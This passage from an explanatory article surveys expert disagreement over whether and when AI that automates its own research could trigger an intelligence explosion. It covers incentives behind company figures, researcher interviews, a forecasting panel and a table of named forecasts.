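The researcher Ege Erdil also had METR's report available and remained much less convinced than Patel. In a debate Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, about two years away, and his median date for full automation was 2040. His forecast shows that someone can take the recent acceleration seriously without expecting it to continue. Erdil had co-written the 2024 study of computer chess that found returns to research effort slightly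 too low for a software-driven explosion.

### Commercial motives and the word "self"

Eryk Salvaggio disputes that AI is improving itself at all, since people still have to define what counts as better. Salvaggio also points to the commercial motives behind the idea of recursive self-improvement.

The first objection counts against stories in which an AI rewrites its own mind, but it matters less for the pace of progress. A company could direct every step and still get new models ten times as often, and the argument for an explosion doesn't require the old and new models to be the same "self".

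Companies have money at stake, which is a reason to discount their predictions, especially when they publish no data that others can check. Clark notes that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million to automate AI research. Its investors presumably wouldn't have paid that much for a tool that made researchers only slightly faster.

Companies can also have commercial reasons to understate the speed-up. The twofold threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, for example, gives the company a reason to report a lower figure. Readers therefore have to consider the incentives behind each figure separately.

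### Interviews and a forecasting panel

Surveys give a broader view than a few prominent writers, but the available ones predate the November evidence. In August and September 2025, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

The 25 researchers interviewed largely agreed that AI would progress from an assistant to a more autonomous developer, but disagreed about what would follow and when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. Company researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased models and internal results. But they also chose to work at companies betting on rapid progress, so their views may partly reflect who joins. The sample is small, so the interviews show the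 range of opinion better than how common each view is.

Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their best coding and research systems for internal use. In METR's later assessment, much of the evidence for a lasting acceleration came from Anthropic's unreleased models. If developers continue to hold back systems like these, outside forecasters will often be working from old information.

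In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

These dates count against a general expectation of superintelligence by 2030, but they are weaker evidence about AI research. One difficult occupation could delay the milestone for years after AI had taken over programming and experiments.

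### Facts, models and the meaning of "imminent"

Some of these disagreements are about facts. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration in September, and METR reported a doubling at Anthropic in November. These findings cover different periods and measures, and more scores could resolve much of the conflict. How much AI contributed to the doubling is also a factual question.

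Davidson points out that if Anthropic's progress doubled without a large increase in effective research labour, the same research effort must have produced more progress than expected. Sceptics who reject AI as the cause would therefore make its present contribution look weaker but a later part of the feedback loop look stronger. This doesn't apply if the doubling came from an increase in compute, which wouldn't be available in a software-driven explosion.

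Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same data. In Cotra's calculation, one doubling leads to a series of faster ones, while Naam and Erdil expect diminishing returns to matter more. Davidson considers METR's report strong evidence that AI will automate its own research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. For example, someone might see an 80% chance of automated AI research by 2029 and a 25% chance that an explosion would soon follow if that happened, which makes the chance of both only 20%.

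Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence in every field. This is plausible because good data and clear measures are scarce outside programming and mathematics. Patel instead expects automated researchers to make so much progress that they soon overcome such gaps. Current trends can't show which view is right, because no company has yet automated its research.

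The remaining disagreements arise because commentators use "imminent" for different events and forecast different things. Mowshowitz notes that a timeline can run until a particular system is created, until it affects the physical world, or until people can no longer change the outcome.

| Source and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, November 2026 | Extreme superintelligence | Within a year, by naive extrapolation |
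| Shlegeris, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About a one in three chance within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Clark, May 2026 | A leading model able to train its successor without human help | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
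| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | An explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April and May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2047 or 2050, if it happens this century |

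Clark's forecast and the panel's could both be right if automated research improved AI's broader abilities fairly slowly. Together, they imply that a model would train its own successor in 2028 but AI wouldn't surpass professionals in every such occupation until 2047, almost two decades later. Someone who expects a fast takeoff would put the two events a year or so apart.
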